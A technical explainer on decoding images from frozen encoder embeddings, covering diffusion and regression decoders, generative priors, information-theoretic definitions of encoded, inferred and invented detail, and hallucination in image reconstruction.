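# Telling encoded content from invented detail in images decoded from embeddings

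## How an image is decoded from a frozen embedding

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Other software uses the embedding instead of the pixels, for example to classify the picture, find similar ones, or predict what a robot's camera will record next. People can't read an embedding directly, so to find out what information it contains, researchers often train a second network, a decoder, to turn it back into a picture. Current decoders can produce pictures as sharp as photographs, but only some of what they show comes from the embedding. The rest comes from the images in the decoder's training set.

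In the usual notation, an encoder $f$ maps an image $x$ to an embedding $h = f(x)$. Researchers freeze the encoder's weights before training the decoder so that the training cannot change the encoder they are studying.

### Encoders trained without pixel reconstruction

An older way of learning embeddings without labels, the autoencoder, comes with a way back to pixels. It compresses an image and rebuilds it, and the half that rebuilds is a decoder. Many of the strongest encoders now in use learn by comparing embeddings with other embeddings. DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins belong to a family whose training makes two altered copies of each image, with different crops and colours, and adjusts the encoder until both copies have similar embeddings. I-JEPA, the system in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), learns by prediction. Its training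 hides several blocks of the image (usually four), and a predictor network estimates the embeddings of the hidden patches from the visible part. The loss is the squared distance between estimate and target,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j\in B_i}\lVert \hat s_j - s_j\rVert^2,$$

where $M$ is the number of hidden blocks, $B_i$ the set of patches in block $i$, $\hat s_j$ the estimate for patch $j$, and $s_j$ the embedding that a slowly updated copy of the encoder gives for that patch. No term contains a pixel.

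When the I-JEPA researchers trained the model to predict pixels instead of embeddings, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on 1 per cent of the labels in ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, fell from 66.9 to 40.7 per cent, even though the pixel version trained for longer. They conjecture that embedding targets let the encoder drop pixel-level detail that is irrelevant to the content. An encoder trained on embedding targets therefore comes without a decoder, and $h$ may no longer contain what a decoder would need. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, lists the lack of readable pixel output as the drawback of this approach.

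One can in principle search for an image without a decoder, by starting from random pixels and changing them step by step until the encoder returns $h$. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) explains that the resulting image has the right embedding but need not look natural, because the encoder also maps a great many meaningless pixel patterns to $h$. The search therefore also needs a model of what natural images look like. A decoder trained on photographs supplies this model, which can also introduce invented detail.

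### The Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Model

Bordes and colleagues built a decoder called the Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Model, or RCDM. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise. They modified Dhariwal and Nichol's Ablated Diffusion Model so that the embedding steers the noise removal.

A training step begins with a photograph $x$ and its embedding $h = f(x)$. The training program picks a noise level $t$ at random and blends the photograph with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ of the same size:

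$$x_t = a_t\,x + b_t\,\varepsilon.$$

At the lowest levels $a_t$ is close to 1 and the photograph is almost intact. At the highest it is close to 0 and almost nothing of the photograph remains. A U-Net (a convolutional network that shrinks the image and then enlarges it again) receives $x_t$, $t$ and $h$, and estimates the noise in the blend. The main loss is the squared error of that estimate, averaged over photographs, noise levels and draws of noise:

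$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, h) - \varepsilon\rVert^2.$$

The embedding enters through conditional batch normalisation. Ordinary batch normalisation rescales each channel of a network's internal activations to a standard mean and variance, then multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another. In the conditional version both numbers depend on the embedding. An activation $u$, in a channel with batch mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, becomes

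$$\gamma(h)\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta(h).$$

Bordes and colleagues reduce the 2,048 numbers of $h$ to 512 with one fully connected layer and feed the result to normalisation layers in every residual block of the U-Net. They also tried the simpler method of combining a linear projection of $h$ with the noise-level signal, and found no visible difference in the samples.

During training, the network learns to use $h$ only where doing so reduces the loss. At a high noise level, almost nothing of the photograph is visible in $x_t$, so the network can lower its error by using the information in $h$ about this photograph and filling in the rest from what photographs usually look like. At a low noise level, the content is already visible in $x_t$, and $h$ adds little. Layout and object identity therefore probably depend on $h$ more directly than fine texture does, since the last steps work mostly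 from a nearly finished image.

To decode an embedding $h$, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the estimated noise, using the same $h$ at each step, until a clean image is left. Starting from a new draw of noise gives a new image. Bordes and colleagues typically show three to nine images per embedding because they interpret details common to all of them as encoded and details that vary as lost. They also checked that the samples re-encode to something close to $h$.

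The training data usually contain only one image for each embedding of 2,048 numbers, whereas a class label such as "dog" has many. The data therefore don't directly show how much images with the same embedding can differ. The network has to infer this from photographs with similar embeddings, so the result depends partly on how smoothly it generalises. IC-GAN, another generator conditioned on embeddings, addresses the scarcity by training on up to 50 nearest neighbours of each embedding. Its samples vary more but lie farther from the embedding used to generate them. Bordes and colleagues wanted images that closely match one embedding, so they paired each embedding only with its own image.

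RCDM needs a new decoder for every encoder. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (2025) avoids this by using Stable Diffusion, a pretrained image generator, and steering the image during sampling to reduce the squared distance between its embedding and the target. The method therefore relies on what Stable Diffusion learned about natural images from its own training data.

### Which output the decoder receives

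The word "embedding" covers several outputs of one encoder, and a decoded image is evidence only about the output that went into the decoder.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and produces a vector for each. With patches of 14 pixels, as in one of the larger I-JEPA encoders, a 224 × 224 image gives a 16 × 16 grid, or 256 vectors of 1,280 numbers. The total is 327,680 numbers, more than twice the 150,528 colour values in the image. "Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture", the I-JEPA paper, averages these vectors into one before decoding it with RCDM. Averaging discards each patch's place in the grid, so information about position survives only where the patch vectors already encoded it. If the background then varies between the decoded images, either the encoder or the averaging may have discarded it.

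Encoders of the DINO and SimCLR family have another pair of outputs, one from the main network (the backbone) and one from a small network on top of it (the projector). The training loss compares the projector's outputs, but users normally discard the projector after training because the backbone's output works better for their tasks. Bordes and colleagues found that linear classifiers on ImageNet scored around ten percentage points higher with the backbone's output. They also trained a separate RCDM for each output. Samples from backbone embeddings kept even the pose and size of the animal in the photograph, while samples from projector embeddings varied much more. This would be expected if the pressure to ignore crops and colours acts mainly where the loss applies. Because the two outputs give quite different pictures, a caption that names only the encoder leaves out which output was decoded.

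The depth of the encoder layers used also affects reconstruction accuracy. In *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) reconstructed photographs from patch grids of the encoder DINOv3. They measured accuracy by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic score that rises as the squared pixel error falls. Averaging over 23 layers gave 27.04 decibels, while averaging over only the last seven gave about 4.5 decibels less, or nearly three times the squared error.

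### Sampling decoders and regression decoders

RCDM is a sampling decoder. It draws images from an approximation of $p(x \mid h)$, the distribution of images that share the embedding $h$. A regression decoder instead returns one image per embedding. It is often trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and the original photograph, and the expected error is smallest when the output is the average of the images compatible with $h$.

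Suppose the photographs with a certain embedding all show the same dog, with a red collar in 70 per cent of them and a blue one in the rest. A regression decoder trained on squared error returns the mean, which is a purple collar. One trained on absolute error returns the median of each colour channel, which gives a plain red collar. A good sampling decoder draws a red collar in about seven images out of ten and a blue one in the others, so its samples show that the embedding does not determine the colour, and roughly how likely each colour is. A viewer could suspect this uncertainty from the purple collar, but not from the regression decoder's plain red one.

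RCDM also minimises a squared error, but it averages over fewer possible images because the estimate at each step has to fit the half-finished image as well as $h$. Once the early steps have made the collar blue, the later steps average only over images with blue collars.

A regression decoder can also produce sharp images. *One Layer Is Enough* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains one on DINOv2 patch features, adding a perceptual loss and an adversarial loss to the reconstruction loss. The perceptual loss compares high-level features of the output and the original, and the adversarial loss penalises outputs that a second network can distinguish from real photographs. A blurry average of plausible images is easy to distinguish from a photograph, so training pushes the decoder towards one plausible version, and the reader sees a single sharp image without the alternatives.

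The type of decoder also affects how much the embedding controls the image. *The Domain Is a Residue* (2026) trained small adapters that change frozen features so that simulated scenes decode as realistic ones. Training with deterministic decoders required an added loss term on the colours, because the adapters could shift the picture's overall tone more easily than with a diffusion decoder, whose model of natural images determined more of the tone.

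### The generative prior, null conditioning and guidance

The generative prior $p(x)$ is what the decoder has learned about images in general. It influences every draw from a sampling decoder. Since the encoder $f$ is a fixed function, $p(x \mid h)$ is $p(x)$ restricted to the images that $f$ maps to $h$, and rescaled. The prior therefore determines how likely a draw is to contain any particular detail that $h$ leaves open.

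Null conditioning is a way to look at the prior alone. In a random share of the training steps, often about one in ten, the training program replaces $h$ with a fixed placeholder that carries no information about the image. The network learns to remove noise with and without an embedding, so sampling with the placeholder draws images from the decoder's approximation of $p(x)$. In generators conditioned on class labels, the placeholder is called the "null class". *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026) uses it when extracting features from such a generator.

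The published RCDM method includes no placeholder. Bordes and colleagues generated unconditional images by adding a little Gaussian noise to the embeddings of random training photographs and decoding the result. The images look realistic apart from some failures, such as a two-headed dog.

Classifier-free guidance combines the two noise estimates. With $\varnothing$ for the placeholder and a guidance weight $w$, the sampler uses

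$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\bigl[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, h) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\bigr].$$

A guidance weight $w$ of 0 gives the prior, a weight of 1 gives the ordinary conditional decoder, and a larger weight exaggerates whatever difference the embedding makes. Guidance aims at a density proportional to $p(x)\,[p(x \mid h)/p(x)]^w$, which real samplers only approximate. In the collar example, if red and blue are equally common under the prior, the share of red collars rises from 70 per cent at a weight of 1 to about 84 per cent at 2 and about 93 per cent at 3, although the embedding stays the same. Anyone who counts how often a detail recurs across samples therefore needs to know $w$.

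Classifier guidance, an older technique, steers the sampler with the gradient of a separate classifier. Bordes and colleagues rejected it for RCDM because they wanted a tool that uses no labels, and because retraining a classifier on the diffusion process's noisy images would have taken a lot of compute.

### Decoders in current use

Image generators now routinely decode frozen features. A representation autoencoder pairs a frozen encoder with a trained pixel decoder, and a separate diffusion model generates new embeddings for the decoder to render. The decoder returns one image for each embedding, so the randomness is in the embedding. Researchers usually score these systems by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real photographs; lower is better. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reported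 an FID of 1.51 without guidance and 1.13 with it on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. Gao and colleagues reported 1.48 without classifier-free guidance and 1.29 with it, and Du and colleagues reached 0.984 with guidance. These scores measure realism and do not show whether any one picture matches a source image.

Roboticists decode frozen features for inspection. A world model predicts how a scene will change when a robot acts, and many recent ones predict only embeddings. The planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) sets a robot arm intermediate goals as embeddings. The paper trains a transformer decoder on frozen V-JEPA 2 features so that people can look at those goals, but the planner never uses the pictures. That decoder minimises absolute pixel error, so a picture can show a definite detail where the embedding leaves it undetermined, as with the red collar. For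 a second task, with DINOv2 features, the paper uses squared error. *H-JEPA* (2026) includes a similar but smaller decoder, trained with squared error to rebuild a whole video frame from a single vector, for visualisation only.

*Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) shows how reconstructions of one held-out frame change as the decoder trains. They become steadily more accurate, although the frozen embedding stays the same. If an early reconstruction lacks a detail that a later one recovers, the detail was therefore missing because of the decoder.

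### A picture complete to the last pixel

The opposite error, crediting the embedding with something the decoder added, is harder to notice. The decoder has to supply all 196,608 numbers in a 256 × 256 colour image, even where the embedding gives no information about them. Training for realism penalises the decoder for leaving an uncertain region grey or blurred.

For some of their figures, Bordes and colleagues used RCDM to decode embeddings at 128 × 128 pixels, then enlarged the results to 512 × 512 with a second network. The second network receives the small image and a randomly chosen class label, but not the embedding. Any detail too fine for the small image to determine therefore comes from the second network, and it looks no different from the rest of the final image.

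The training set also affects the decoded image at larger scales. An RCDM trained on ImageNet poorly reproduced segmentation masks of street scenes, which mark the road, the cars and so on in flat colours. Bordes and colleagues then trained another RCDM on such masks, with the same frozen encoder, and it reproduced them almost exactly. The embeddings therefore already held the information, but the first decoder had rendered them using what it had learned from photographs.

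A more accurate decoder can produce less realistic images. Du and colleagues compared two decoders on identical features of the same validation photographs. One had a better PSNR (27.52 against 27.04 decibels) but a worse FID (0.42 against 0.18), so its pictures were closer to the originals but, as a set, less like real photographs. With null conditioning, a decoder gets no embedding and still completes the picture. It would draw the dog's collar sharply with or without the embedding, so the collar's sharpness is no evidence that its colour came from $h$.

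## What it means for a detail to be encoded, inferred or invented

A red collar in a decoded image can have three origins. The embedding may differ between dogs with red collars and dogs with blue ones. It may contain nothing about collars but indicate a breed whose owners mostly buy red ones. Or it may have no bearing on the collar, so that the decoder draws red exactly as often as it would without an embedding. All three can produce identical images, so the definitions have to refer to how the embedding varies with the original image.

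### Definitions

Let $a$ be a detail with a fixed list of possible values, such as the colour of the collar. Its entropy, $H(a) = -\sum p(a)\log_2 p(a)$, measures in bits how uncertain the value is; a fair coin has 1 bit. The mutual information

$$I(a;h) = H(a) - H(a\mid h)$$

is the average number of bits by which knowing the embedding reduces that uncertainty. The conditional version, $I(a;h\mid c)$, is the reduction for someone who already knows the context $c$, meaning other content of the image that tends to accompany the detail, such as the breed. For a given encoder and a given population of images:

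- An invented detail has $I(a;h) = 0$. The embedding has no bearing on it.
- An inferred detail has $I(a;h) > 0$ but $I(a;h\mid c) = 0$. Everything the embedding reveals about it comes by way of the context.
- An encoded detail has both quantities above zero. Even among images with the same context, the embedding varies with the detail.

Whether a detail is encoded, inferred or invented doesn't depend on whether it matches the original. An invented collar colour can match by chance, and an inferred one matches as often as the association it relies on holds. A decoder can also draw an encoded detail wrongly, as the photograph-trained RCDM did with the street-scene masks.

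### Bananas, plums and a green banana

Suppose a collection of pictures has as many bananas as plums, and 90 per cent of the bananas and 10 per cent of the plums are yellow. Colour is classed only as yellow or not yellow, and the embedding stores only the category of the fruit.

Half of the fruits are yellow, so the entropy of colour is 1 bit. Within each category the split is 90 to 10, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The embedding therefore provides 0.53 bits of information about colour, even though the encoder discards colour. Given the category, the embedding adds nothing about colour, so $I(\text{colour};h\mid\text{category})$ is 0 and the colour is inferred.

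A decoder that samples colours in the right proportions will match the original's colour in 82 per cent of cases ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), and one that always draws the more common colour will match it in 90 per cent. Anyone who judged by accuracy would conclude that the encoder registers colour. Other encoders give other combinations:

| What the embedding stores | Bits about colour | Bits about colour for someone who knows the category | Status of the colour |
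|---|---|---|---|
| Category only | 0.53 | 0 | Inferred |
| Colour only, wrong in a random 10% of images | 0.53 | 0.21 | Encoded |
| Category and colour | 1 | 0.47 | Encoded |
| Background only, unrelated to the fruit | 0 | 0 | Invented |

An encoder that registers colour unreliably and one that doesn't register it at all can thus have the same mutual information with colour. Where the embedding determines the category, the total splits exactly:

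$$I(\text{colour};h) = I(\text{colour};\text{category}) + I(\text{colour};h\mid\text{category}).$$

For the encoder that stores both category and colour, the 1 bit of information about colour splits into 0.53 and 0.47 bits. Anyone who knew the category and the usual colours of fruit could supply the 0.53 bits. The other 0.47 bits can only come from an encoder that stored the colour.

If the original image shows a green banana and the embedding stores only the category, the embedding is the same as for any other banana. About nine in ten decoded samples will be yellow, and their colour is inferred and wrong. The rest will not be yellow, and their colour is inferred and right, but only by chance, since a yellow original would have produced the same mixture of samples. The embedding has lowered the probability of the true colour from 0.5 to 0.1, which contributes $\log_2(0.1/0.5) = -2.32$ bits.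 A yellow banana contributes +0.85 bits, and the weighted average of the two is the 0.53 bits found above. An embedding can therefore be informative about a detail on average and still lower the probability of the true detail for an unusual image.

To distinguish encoding from inference, the population must also include images in which the detail is unusual for its context. If every banana were yellow and no plum were, knowing the category would leave no uncertainty about colour, and the conditional information would be 0 for any encoder, even one that registered colour perfectly. If photographs of unusual cases are scarce, a researcher can make them, for instance by recolouring a banana, and then check whether the embedding changes.

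Whether a detail counts as encoded or inferred also depends on what we treat as already known. Suppose an encoder stores only the object's category and whether the picture shows an orchard or a shop, and green bananas mostly appear in orchards. If we know only the category, the embedding still helps to predict colour, so colour counts as encoded. If we also know the setting, the embedding no longer helps, so colour counts as inferred. Anyone who claims that a detail is encoded should therefore say which associations they have ruled out.

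An embedding can also encode a relation between two details without revealing either of them. If it stores only whether a dog's collar and lead are the same colour, and all colours are equally common, then the match is encoded but the colour is invented, because the decoder has no information about which colour to use.

### The data-processing inequality

A decoder of this kind receives the embedding and random noise, and the noise has nothing to do with the original photograph. The original $x$, the embedding $h$ and the decoded image $\hat x$ therefore form a chain in which each step depends only on the result of the step before. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that information cannot increase along such a chain. For any detail $a$ of the original,

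$$I(a;\hat x) \le I(a;h).$$

*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) applies the same inequality to the successive layers of a network. For images decoded from embeddings, it means that no decoder, however large or well trained, can produce a picture with more information about the original than the embedding contains. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the inequality also applies to the whole set of samples.

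The inequality allows a decoder to add details, including correct ones. In the fruit example, the colour of a sampled fruit carries 0.32 bits of information about the colour of the original. A viewer who also recognises the fruit by its shape gets back to 0.53 bits, the most any decoder can provide.

The argument fails if the decoder receives anything besides the embedding that depends on the original photograph, such as a caption, or a partly noised copy that the sampler starts from instead of pure noise.

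### When every image has its own embedding

The definitions count too many details as encoded when applied to real encoders, which rarely give two different photographs exactly the same embedding. If every image in a collection has its own embedding, then $h$ identifies the image and therefore every detail in it, so $H(a\mid h)$ is 0 for every $a$, and $I(a;h\mid c)$ equals $H(a\mid c)$. Any detail that varies within its context then counts as encoded, even a bruise on one end of a banana.

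If a deterministic encoder gives each of a million equally likely photographs a different embedding, the mutual information between photographs and embeddings is about 20 bits, whether the encoder is good or bad. A cryptographic hash, a string of characters that a program computes from the image file, would also give about 20 bits. Scrambling the embedding reversibly doesn't change the mutual information, because no invertible transformation does. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) makes the general point that, for finite data, the mutual information between the input and a deterministic representation can become constant or otherwise uninformative.

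If pixel values are continuous, the mutual information between an image and its embedding is often infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves this for networks whose input and output are both continuous. *GILBO* (2018) limits the infinite case to invertible networks and gives the sign function as a many-to-one map with finite information, since learning whether a number is positive or negative gives exactly 1 bit. But non-invertible networks can also have infinite mutual information. For example, a map that keeps the exact brightness of one pixel and discards its neighbour isn't invertible, yet its output has infinite mutual information with the pair, because specifying an exact real number takes infinitely many yes-or-no questions. The mutual information can therefore be infinite even when half the image is completely lost.

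Computers store numbers with limited precision, so an embedding can hold only a finite amount of information. *GILBO* puts the limit at 26 bits per number, which gives an embedding of 2,048 numbers room for about 53,000 bits. Since 44 bits are enough to give each of ten trillion photographs its own label, limited precision doesn't prevent an embedding from uniquely identifying its photograph.

One remedy is to set a tolerance $\epsilon$ and count embeddings within that distance of each other as the same. The preimage set of an embedding then contains many images, and a detail is encoded at that tolerance only if changing it moves the embedding farther than $\epsilon$. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) describes a related method that adds noise to the embedding before estimating the information. The tolerance should match how people will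 use the embedding. A reasonable choice might be the distance between the embeddings of a photograph and a recompressed copy of it, since differences that small are unlikely to matter.

However, a tolerance treats all directions in the embedding alike. A detail might shift the embedding only slightly but always in the same direction, which would make it easy to read. The other remedy is therefore to specify what is reading the embedding.

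### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the all-powerful observer of Shannon's theory with a stated family of readers $\mathcal V$. Each reader $q$ takes the embedding, or nothing at all (written $\varnothing$), and returns a probability for each value of the detail. The uncertainty that remains is the average surprise of the best reader in the family,

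$$H_{\mathcal V}(a\mid h) = \inf_{q\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\bigl[-\log q[h](a)\bigr],$$

and the usable information is the reduction that the embedding brings:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to a) = H_{\mathcal V}(a\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(a\mid h).$$

The family must include readers that ignore the embedding, so that usable information is never negative. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If the readers are linear and predict a number with fixed Gaussian uncertainty, usable information equals the share of variance that a linear regression explains ($R^2$) multiplied by the total variance. Linear probes, which a later section covers, are readers of this kind.

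Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with encryption. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But the encrypted version has almost no usable information for a reader that can only process ordinary language.

The fruit encoder can show the same effect. Suppose it writes the category as two numbers, each +1 or −1. The numbers are equal for bananas and opposite for plums, and all four combinations are equally common. Each number is +1 for half of the bananas and half of the plums, and no weighted sum separates the fruits. A linear reader recovers 0 bits about the category, while a reader that can multiply the two numbers recovers the full 1 bit, and with it the 0.53 bits about colour.

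Processing can therefore increase usable information. Xu and colleagues call this a violation of the data-processing inequality, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) repeats that description. *Data Checklist* (2024) disagrees, saying that processing only makes existing information easier to use, so the inequality stands. The wording in *Data Checklist* is better, because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and doesn't apply to usable information, which is a different quantity.

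A decoded image can plainly show a detail that a linear probe could not extract from the embedding, for example if the decoder multiplies the two numbers and draws a banana based on the product. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't prove that the decoder invented the detail. The decoder still cannot add information about the original, because that limit concerns mutual information.

Specifying the reader also deals with the problem of distinct embeddings, provided the reader is tested on new images. A large enough network could memorise which hash belongs to which photograph and describe each photograph perfectly. It would do no better than chance on the hash of an unseen photograph, whereas a reader that had learned how an encoder represents colour would still work. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* points out that the new images have to come from the same population as the training images.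 It also notes that the information for a single example can be negative, as it was for the green banana.

So "encoded" is short for "encoded for this reader, given this context". *Data Checklist* covers a conditional form of usable information, which can replace $I(a;h\mid c)$ in the definitions.

### Linear encoders, where the split is exact

For a linear encoder, one can divide an image into a part that the embedding determines and a part that it doesn't. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) does this for medical scanners, which it models as $h = Ax + n$. Here $x$ is the image, the matrix $A$ describes the scanner, $n$ is noise, and the measurements $h$ take the place of the embedding. The null space of $A$ is the set of patterns that $A$ maps to zero, so adding one of them to an image leaves the measurements unchanged.

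To divide an image, Bhadra and colleagues use a truncated pseudoinverse $A_P^+$, which undoes $A$ wherever that is possible without greatly amplifying the noise:

$$x_{\text{meas}} = A_P^+A\,x, \qquad x_{\text{null}} = x - x_{\text{meas}}.$$

The measurement component $x_{\text{meas}}$ can be recovered from $h$ in a stable way. The null component $x_{\text{null}}$ cannot, and any reconstruction that contains one has taken it from a prior. Each component has its own hallucination map:

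$$\text{measurement map} = \hat x_{\text{meas}} - A_P^+h, \qquad \text{null map} = \mathbb 1(\hat x_{\text{null}})\odot(\hat x_{\text{null}} - x_{\text{null}}).$$

The indicator $\mathbb 1$ is 1 at pixels where the reconstruction's null component isn't zero and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

A two-pixel image shows how the maps work. Suppose the encoder stores only the sum of the two pixels and the original is (3, 1), so $h = 4$. The measurement component is (2, 2) and the null component is (1, −1). A decoder that returns (1, 3) gets the sum right, so its measurement map is zero, but its null map is (−2, 2). A decoder that returns the average, (2, 2), loses the contrast between the pixels but doesn't invent any. Its output has no null component, and because of the indicator both its maps are zero.

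You can compute the measurement map from $h$ and the reconstruction alone, but the null map also requires the original image. So in the linear case too, someone who has the embedding but not the original image can find where a reconstruction contradicts the embedding, but not whether the rest of the reconstruction is right.

Bhadra and colleagues simulated an MRI scanner that records a third of the usual data, and trained a U-Net on 2,500 adult brain images to fill in the rest. They tested it on 69 more adult images and on 69 images of children with epilepsy, taken on different scanners. In the regions the null map marked, they compared each reconstruction with the original using structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images. The U-Net's median was 0.84 for the adults and 0.75 for the children. Two methods that don't learn from other scans had medians of 0.71 and 0.73 for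 the adults, and 0.73 and 0.76 for the children.

The measurements lacked the null component in both groups, so the U-Net's advantage on adults came from associations it had learned from other adult brains. It inferred details well for adults but less well for children, because the associations were different in children's brains, although the change of scanner may also have contributed to the drop.

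All the reconstructions also contained a false structure caused by noise in the simulated measurements. Bhadra and colleagues don't count it as a hallucination, because no prior produced it. An error in a decoded image can likewise come from the embedding itself.

Splitting an image into measurement and null components separates what is encoded from what isn't, but it doesn't separate inferred details from invented ones. Whether a detail is inferred or invented depends on how strongly the two components are associated in real images. The split is also between patterns of pixels, so a detail such as the colour of a collar may lie partly in each component.

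### What changes for nonlinear encoders

Most of this construction depends on linearity, but the image encoders in this field are nonlinear. With a linear encoder, a pattern that is invisible in one image is invisible in all of them. A nonlinear encoder may encode the colour of a collar in a close-up but not when the dog is far away, so the invisible changes have to be worked out separately for each image. One also cannot add an encoded part and a null part to get the image back, because the embedding of a sum is no longer the sum of the embeddings. A linear map can approximate the encoder around a given image, but only for small changes, not for large ones such as turning a yellow banana green.

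There is also no counterpart to the pseudoinverse, which reconstructs an image without any prior and so provides a reference for measuring the prior's effect. *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) states that the regions analogous to a null space cannot be computed explicitly for general nonlinear operators.

The preimage set does apply to embeddings, because *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) defines it for any continuous map $f$ with noise smaller than $\epsilon$. It is the set of all realistic images that could have produced the observed measurement. The paper calls a decoder consistent if re-encoding its output gives the measurement back to within $\epsilon$. A decoder hallucinates a detail if the original lacks that detail but the decoder reliably returns something close to the original with the detail added.

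For a consistent decoder, such a detail must be almost invisible to the encoder. Suppose the original is $x$, the measurement is $f(x) + e$ and the decoder returns $x'$, which contains the false detail. Consistency means that $f(x')$ lies within $\epsilon$ of the measurement, and the measurement lies within $\epsilon$ of $f(x)$. The two embeddings can therefore be at most $2\epsilon$ apart:

$$\lVert f(x') - f(x)\rVert \le 2\epsilon.$$

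If a green banana and a yellow one have embeddings farther apart than that, a consistent decoder cannot exchange them.

The diameter of the preimage set is the largest distance between any two images in it. Iagaru and colleagues also prove, in the other direction, that a consistent decoder whose outputs for one embedding are all nearly alike will hallucinate, for some original in the set, a detail of almost half the diameter. This applies to every consistent decoder that returns a single image, however well trained. A sampling decoder is exempt only if its samples are spread widely enough. To estimate the diameter, one can collect images whose embeddings fall within the tolerance and take the largest distance between any two. The estimate can't be too high, but it will be too low if the collection lacks the images that differ most.

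### Definitions of hallucination in image restoration

Image restoration recovers a clean picture from a degraded one, such as a blurred or masked image, so the degradation plays the encoder's role. In recent work on restoration, Kim and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the measurement, so that $f(\hat x) \ne f(x)$, and extrinsic if it agrees with the measurement but not with the original. Re-encoding can reveal intrinsic hallucinations, but detecting extrinsic ones requires the original or outside knowledge. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead divides hallucinations by appearance into visible artefacts (Type I), which a viewer can often spot without the original, and plausible details that don't match the original (Type II).

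A yellow banana decoded from the embedding of a green one is extrinsic and Type II. Iagaru and colleagues count it as a hallucination if the decoder produces it reliably and the difference is large enough to matter. They concede that no single threshold can define "large enough", because the concept itself is fuzzy. People also find the boundary hard to draw. When Kim and colleagues asked two experts to mark hallucinated patches in 50 images, the experts' agreement was only 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues give 0.60 as the accepted minimum.

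All these definitions require the detail to be wrong. Jin and colleagues come closest to defining hallucination by origin, since they also require that the reconstruction procedure introduced or amplified the detail, but they too exclude details that match the original. This makes sense for someone restoring a medical scan, because a correct guess does no harm. But a correct guess can mislead a researcher who wants to know what an encoder retains. If the decoder guesses that a banana is yellow and the original was yellow, the colour isn't a hallucination under any of these definitions, yet it would lead the researcher to conclude that the encoder retained colour. A hallucination detector validated on labels that follow these definitions can't be expected to flag it.

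### RoboJEPA, a case known by construction

One normally has to test whether a detail reached the embedding, but the design of one recent decoder shows this for most of its output. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) presents a world model for robots that predicts the embeddings of a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, and a diffusion decoder that turns the embeddings into video for people to watch. Each of the decoder's training clips has 33 frames. The encoder receives every fourth frame, nine in all, and the decoder has to produce the whole clip. The other 24 frames never enter the encoder.

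Let $m$ be the missing frames and $s$ the frames the encoder receives. The embedding depends only on $s$, so $I(m;h\mid s) = 0$, just as the fruit's colour added nothing once the category was known. But $I(m;h)$ is still well above zero. For example, if a gripper is beside a cup in one encoded frame and touching it in the next, the missing frames between them almost certainly show the approach. Most of what the decoder draws there is inferred, and much of it is probably right, because at 20 frames per second the two encoded frames are only a fifth of a second apart. A lamp that flickered during a single missing frame would leave no trace in the embedding, so if the decoder drew a flicker there, it would be invented.

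The design doesn't show whether any given detail in the nine encoded frames survived the encoder. Zholus and colleagues found that the decoder needs only two denoising steps, and they attribute this to the embeddings, which they think already fix most of the appearance. They may well be right, but a decoder trained on footage of the same recurring robot arms and tables could also need few steps, because its prior would already favour one version of the scene.

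## Baselines: what the decoder draws without the embedding

Suppose someone decodes the embedding of one dog photograph many times, and every sample shows a nose and a red collar. To judge whether either detail came from the embedding, we need to know how often the same decoder draws it without the embedding. Let $p(a\mid h)$ be the share of samples from $h$ that contain a detail $a$, and $p(a)$ the share of samples without an embedding that contain it. The embedding then contributes

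$$\log_2\frac{p(a\mid h)}{p(a)}$$

bits to the detail. If the decoder learned from dog photographs, perhaps 98 per cent of its unconditional samples show a nose and 4 per cent show a red collar. The nose then gets $\log_2(1/0.98) = 0.03$ bits and the collar $\log_2(1/0.04) = 4.6$ bits, although both appear in every sample from $h$.

A score near zero means that this photograph can't show whether the encoder registers noses. If another photograph shows a dog from behind and none of the samples from its embedding has a nose, the missing nose gets $\log_2(1/0.02) = 5.6$ bits. Testing whether an encoder registers a common detail therefore requires photographs that lack it.

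The baseline usually needs more samples than the embedding. If nine samples from $h$ all show the collar, the true share is probably above 72 per cent, so treating it as 100 per cent probably changes the result by less than half a bit. But if 4 of 100 unconditional samples show a red collar, the true share could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 per cent, and the result for the collar could be anywhere from 3.3 to 6.5 bits.

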